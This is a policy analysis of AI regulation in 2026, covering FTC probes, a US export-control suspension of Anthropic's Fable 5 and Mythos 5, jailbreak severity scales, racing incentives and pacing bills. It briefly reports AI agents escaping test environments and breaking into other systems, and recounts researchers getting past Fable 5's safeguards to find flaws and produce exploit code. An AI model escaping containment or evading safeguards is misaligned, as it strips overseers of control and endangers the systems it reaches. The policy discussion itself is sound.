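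The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 4). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the law (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission will have the least power before release, when developers are deciding what is safe.

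The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported that month in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. An investigation doesn't mean either company broke the law.

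The commission generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A sentence like "We never intentionally degrade our models" is therefore risky even if it is true about Anthropic's intentions, because customers could reasonably understand it to mean that quality won't fall. Anthropic has a good defense in this case, because the same post described three ways in which quality had fallen.

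Customers can also get a legally binding promise by negotiating a contract. A bank that depends on a model could ask for a fixed version, a month's notice of changes and a refund if the model's score on an agreed test drops. An individual subscriber has much less bargaining power and usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company that faces penalties for broken promises can keep them more carefully or make fewer of them. When the promises are voluntary, making fewer is often easier. A lawyer who sees the sentence "we will pause if testers find a universal jailbreak" will probably suggest changing "will" to "may". Consumer protection law adds to the incentive to be vague, because courts usually treat vague boasts less seriously than specific claims.

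The evidence that this has happened is limited. Frameworks were already vague in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, although companies knew by then that it was coming. Anthropic cited competitors, not lawsuits, when it retreated from its promise to pause. California's fines are too small to explain much. If a precise promise carried a 10% chance of a $1 million fine each year, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in AI sales.

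The EU's larger fines are more likely to change how companies behave, but also more likely to make them write vaguer commitments. Lawmakers can limit this vagueness by specifying what a framework must contain. They could require each developer to name the test it uses for a dangerous ability, the result that triggers stronger safeguards, and what it will do if those safeguards fail. Leaving out the numbers would then break the law, so a company could no longer protect itself by being vague.

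More ambitious goals are better left voluntary, with penalties only for lying about progress. Anthropic's list of safety goals is a reasonable model for this. If regulators fined the company each time it missed one, it would probably set easier goals.

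## Acting under pressure from governments and competitors

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act gave developers months to prepare, but a US government order to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, took effect immediately, and the company shut off its two newest models for every customer. Pressure from competitors acts more slowly. Company leaders, employees and lawmakers have proposed shared limits to relieve it, but the limits in place so far are mostly voluntary.

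### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the national security think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had got past the safeguards. It reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. Anthropic's own accounts omit that last detail.

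The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

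A rule about foreigners led Anthropic to close the models to Americans too, because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Checking the account holder's passport wouldn't have been enough for business customers. Many companies build a model into their own software, so one account can carry requests from employees of different nationalities. Under export rules, letting a foreign colleague in the same office use the model can count as an export.

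On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. Defenders had lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although the reported problem was with Fable 5's safeguards.

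Much of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic:

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The Commerce Department sent the order | A US official confirmed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) |
| Amazon researchers got past the safeguards | Anthropic and CNAS |
| The order gave no details, and the government had offered only verbal evidence by June 12 | Anthropic alone |
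| Weaker models could do the same tasks | Anthropic alone |
| A new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| Government testers consider the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's description of their view |
| The problem was minor | Disputed; the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" |

Anthropic's most important claim is that weaker models could match Fable 5's results. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. If that is right, closing Fable 5 withheld almost no capability that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same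 technique would unlock more, and Anthropic's assurance that it didn't is hard to check from outside. The company's first statement also mentioned only the identification of minor, known flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 account.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model, because the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Testing supports this objection. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. A pause of a few days to examine Amazon's report would have been defensible, but it is harder to justify closing a product for 18 days without publishing the evidence or saying what the company had to do to reopen it.

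To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. It expects any answers that still get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. The safety margin was already wide, and the new classifier flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If the original problem was as minor as Anthropic maintains, programmers got a worse product that summer for little gain in safety. Anthropic may still have been right to accept this, since the alternative was to keep the model offline until the dispute was settled.

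### Planning for a sudden suspension

A release plan should name a replacement model that customers can switch to the same day. Anthropic had Opus 4.8, Fable 5's usual fallback, which the order didn't affect. However, Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to review a substitute against its own data rules and promises to customers before using it. A hospital can't complete that review on a Friday night, so the developer could ask business customers to choose and test a substitute when they first adopt a model.

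Customers also need notice of exactly what has stopped working. Some use a model without knowing it, because a supplier's software sends requests to the newest version. The notice should list every model name and connection affected, explain whether requests will fail or go to another model, and say when the next update will come. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to record when access stopped and which model they used instead. Developers could supply that record automatically.

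Developers would also benefit from being able to close only part of a service. Anthropic already verifies organizations that want restricted models, and the partial approval of June 26 applied to US organizations. Checking every ordinary user's nationality would be expensive and intrusive, and many people would refuse. A developer could limit the checks to business customers that want a better chance of keeping access under a similar order.

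Finally, the company needs a government contact who can make decisions. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but that didn't prevent the order or get it lifted quickly. The two sides should agree beforehand on who can order a suspension, who receives the evidence on each side, and how soon they will meet. Anthropic has since promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers and to create a team that watches around the clock for reports of important jailbreaks.

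Anthropic has also opened a channel for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings after coordinating the timing, without signing a confidentiality agreement. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs entirely, which makes it more likely that a finding will reach officials before it reaches the company.

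### Scales for judging a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to decide whether the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic published a draft scale after the models returned, having worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS had proposed a different one on June 26. The two overlap as follows:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
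| How much dangerous ability does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Not scored separately |
| Does it keep working through long tasks? | Not scored separately | Depth |

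Anthropic adds up its four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. This rule is useful because a developer with a model to sell will usually want a lower score.

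The draft measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same result would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably have been CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was correct. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute unless both sides trusted whoever made the comparison. CNAS would address this by having two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from several companies. The government would then match its response to the result, from asking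 for a fix to cutting off public access. This would be slower than relying on the developer's tests, but probably faster than the 18 days it took without a procedure.

### The June executive order and testing before release

The government had begun to set up a procedure for new models shortly before the Fable dispute. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The process has these main steps:

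1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

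The 30 days come before trusted partners get access, so the public would normally wait longer. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the wording. A full month would be more time than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, and government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks. But because the threshold is also classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats two companies' models alike.

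The order specifies that this part doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department shut down two models under a different legal power, which that clause didn't restrict. A developer can still decline the testing, but it now knows that the government can stop a model after release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), describes a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

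When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to important new models and their safeguards, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks and send it advance copies of threat reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX later accepted broader commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor who starts in December can do little about a model released that month, so the releases of early 2027 will be the first real test of the auditing commitment.

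### "If we hold back, a less careful rival will release"

Developers often defend a release by pointing to their competitors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we withhold this model, a rival will soon release one that is about as capable.
2. The rival will have weaker safeguards.
3. The public will then face at least as much danger as if we had released ours.
4. We will also lose money and influence that we could have used to make AI safer.
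5. Therefore, we should release the model.

The first premise is true over a year but often false over a few weeks. Amodei says the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company three months ahead could wait six weeks to improve a classifier, and its rival would still have nothing comparable to release. But if it withholds the model indefinitely, even open-weight developers catch up. Moonshot took less than five months to roughly match Mythos 5's hacking ability.

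The second premise was accurate for one rival, Moonshot, which published its model's weights, but much less accurate for another, OpenAI, which restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber and delayed GPT-6 Astra.

The third premise leaves out what people can do with the extra time. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and those repairs will still protect users when everyone has a similar model. Two models on the market can also be more dangerous than one, because an attacker who can't get past the first company's safeguards can try the second's.

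*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends a version of the fourth premise. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes careful practices attractive to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a company can have this influence from second place, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The influence is probably real, but it doesn't show that any particular model has to be released this month.

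A simple table shows why two companies might both release too early even if neither wants to. The numbers are invented, and they combine each company's profit with the value it places on avoiding harm. Company A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. So they both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

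Small changes to the payoffs can change the outcome. Suppose a company that releases alone loses 1.5 because customers and officials blame it for going first. Releasing alone is then worth 2.5, so A prefers to wait if it expects B to wait. If p is the probability that B waits, A does better on average by waiting when 3p + (1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/3. Each company then needs good evidence of what the other will do, which outside inspectors could provide.

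Suppose a law imposes the same loss of 1.5 on any company that releases early, even if its rival does too. Waiting is then better in both columns (3 against 2.5, and 1 against 0.5), so neither company has to trust the other. The law would work less well if a third company, perhaps abroad, could ignore it and take their customers.

The argument is therefore a reasonable objection to one company withholding a model forever, but a poor reason to skip a few weeks of testing. When the payoffs resemble those in the first table, it is a reason for a shared rule.

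### Clauses that let safeguards follow a rival's

Some developers have written this argument into their safety frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

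Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 policy goes further, making even Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors have done.

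There are good reasons for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of dangerous help, blocking that help in other models mostly inconveniences honest users. A company that kept every restriction might also lose its customers to the least careful developer. A published clause with conditions is also better than an executive quietly making the same decision under pressure.

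But clauses like these can lower standards across the industry, a danger Stelling and colleagues warn of in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. Suppose five companies in turn each release a model that raises the total risk by 10%. Each can truthfully claim to have added only a little, yet the risk ends up 61% higher than at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can still be careless even if it is slightly stricter than a very careless rival.

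A better clause would apply only to the ability the rival has made available, and only after an outside tester has confirmed that the two models are comparable. It would also expire after, say, 90 days unless the company renewed it. Under those rules, Kimi K3.1 Pro might justify letting Fable find more kinds of software flaw, but not relaxing a biology classifier.

### Proposals for slowing down together

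In July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked for help with the problem in the payoff table. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but doesn't call for an immediate one. The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. Senior staff signed it too, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

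In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement with independent checks instead of waiting for the government. But competitors that agree among themselves to delay products may violate antitrust law, so the companies would probably need official approval.

The same month, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. He proposed giving evaluators the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China while the United States kept its export controls. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed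 work. Only Sam Altman's response included a commitment that outsiders could check. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he promised to give evaluators the same access as employees at OpenAI too.

Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government control the overall pace. Under the limit on self-improvement, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. Without a wait, each model could immediately help build a stronger one, leaving people little time to check it. The rule wouldn't itself delay public release, so customers could in principle get the model before the company's own AI researchers do.

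The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident forced it to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, dates the delay from November to January and notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests, though only weakly, that the delay didn't alarm investors.

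The waiting period may have less effect than it seems. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a forecasting model of how AI research might speed up. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei hoped in September to gain an extra year or two. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The forecast depends on many uncertain assumptions, but its explanation is convincing.

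Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Over the six further generations of Claude he imagines, the waits would total only 84 days. A two-week wait is still useful as a trial because it will show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research and how much work this delays. Anthropic should publish what it learns from the trial.

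### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September. He agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it, and asked why the industry should police itself.

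The suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead may benefit if everyone slows down, and a large company can more easily afford auditors and risk assessments than a small one can. But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic, and a company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would not have asked for them. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly delay whichever company is ahead and let the others catch up. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules, and thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

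Amodei's position on state laws has become somewhat firmer. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that Congress could override state law in specific areas if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal. By November, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard. Lawmakers can guard against regulatory capture by judging each rule separately and exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

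### The bills before Congress

Senators already had several AI bills in September, including John Kennedy's proposal for a kill switch and Bernie Sanders's for a ban on superintelligence. None had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. By December 4, there were three more detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

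| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Developers need approval first | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
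| Direct limits on the pace of progress | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to changing the payoffs in the two-company table. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and could require human oversight of AI research. The Act would also cover a model's use inside the company, where several of the 2026 incidents began. Its weakness is that, to enforce a limit, the regulator would have to measure accurately how fast capabilities grow, which METR found difficult even with months of access to Anthropic.

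The MONITOR Act's approval rule is simpler to enforce, but it applies only at release, so a developer could keep using a stronger model internally while it waited for permission. The FRONTIER Act would burden companies the least and leave the most to their judgment.

None of these bills could recall an open-weight model that a foreign company had already published. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not set a shared limit. Estimates put open-weight models 6 to 9 months behind. If those estimates are right, Congress could still slow the American companies for a few months without letting Moonshot take the lead.

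The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. At the pace of Fable's releases in 2026, the companies could release many more models before then. But the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, so it is urgent to agree on what evidence justifies such an order and how a company can get it lifted.
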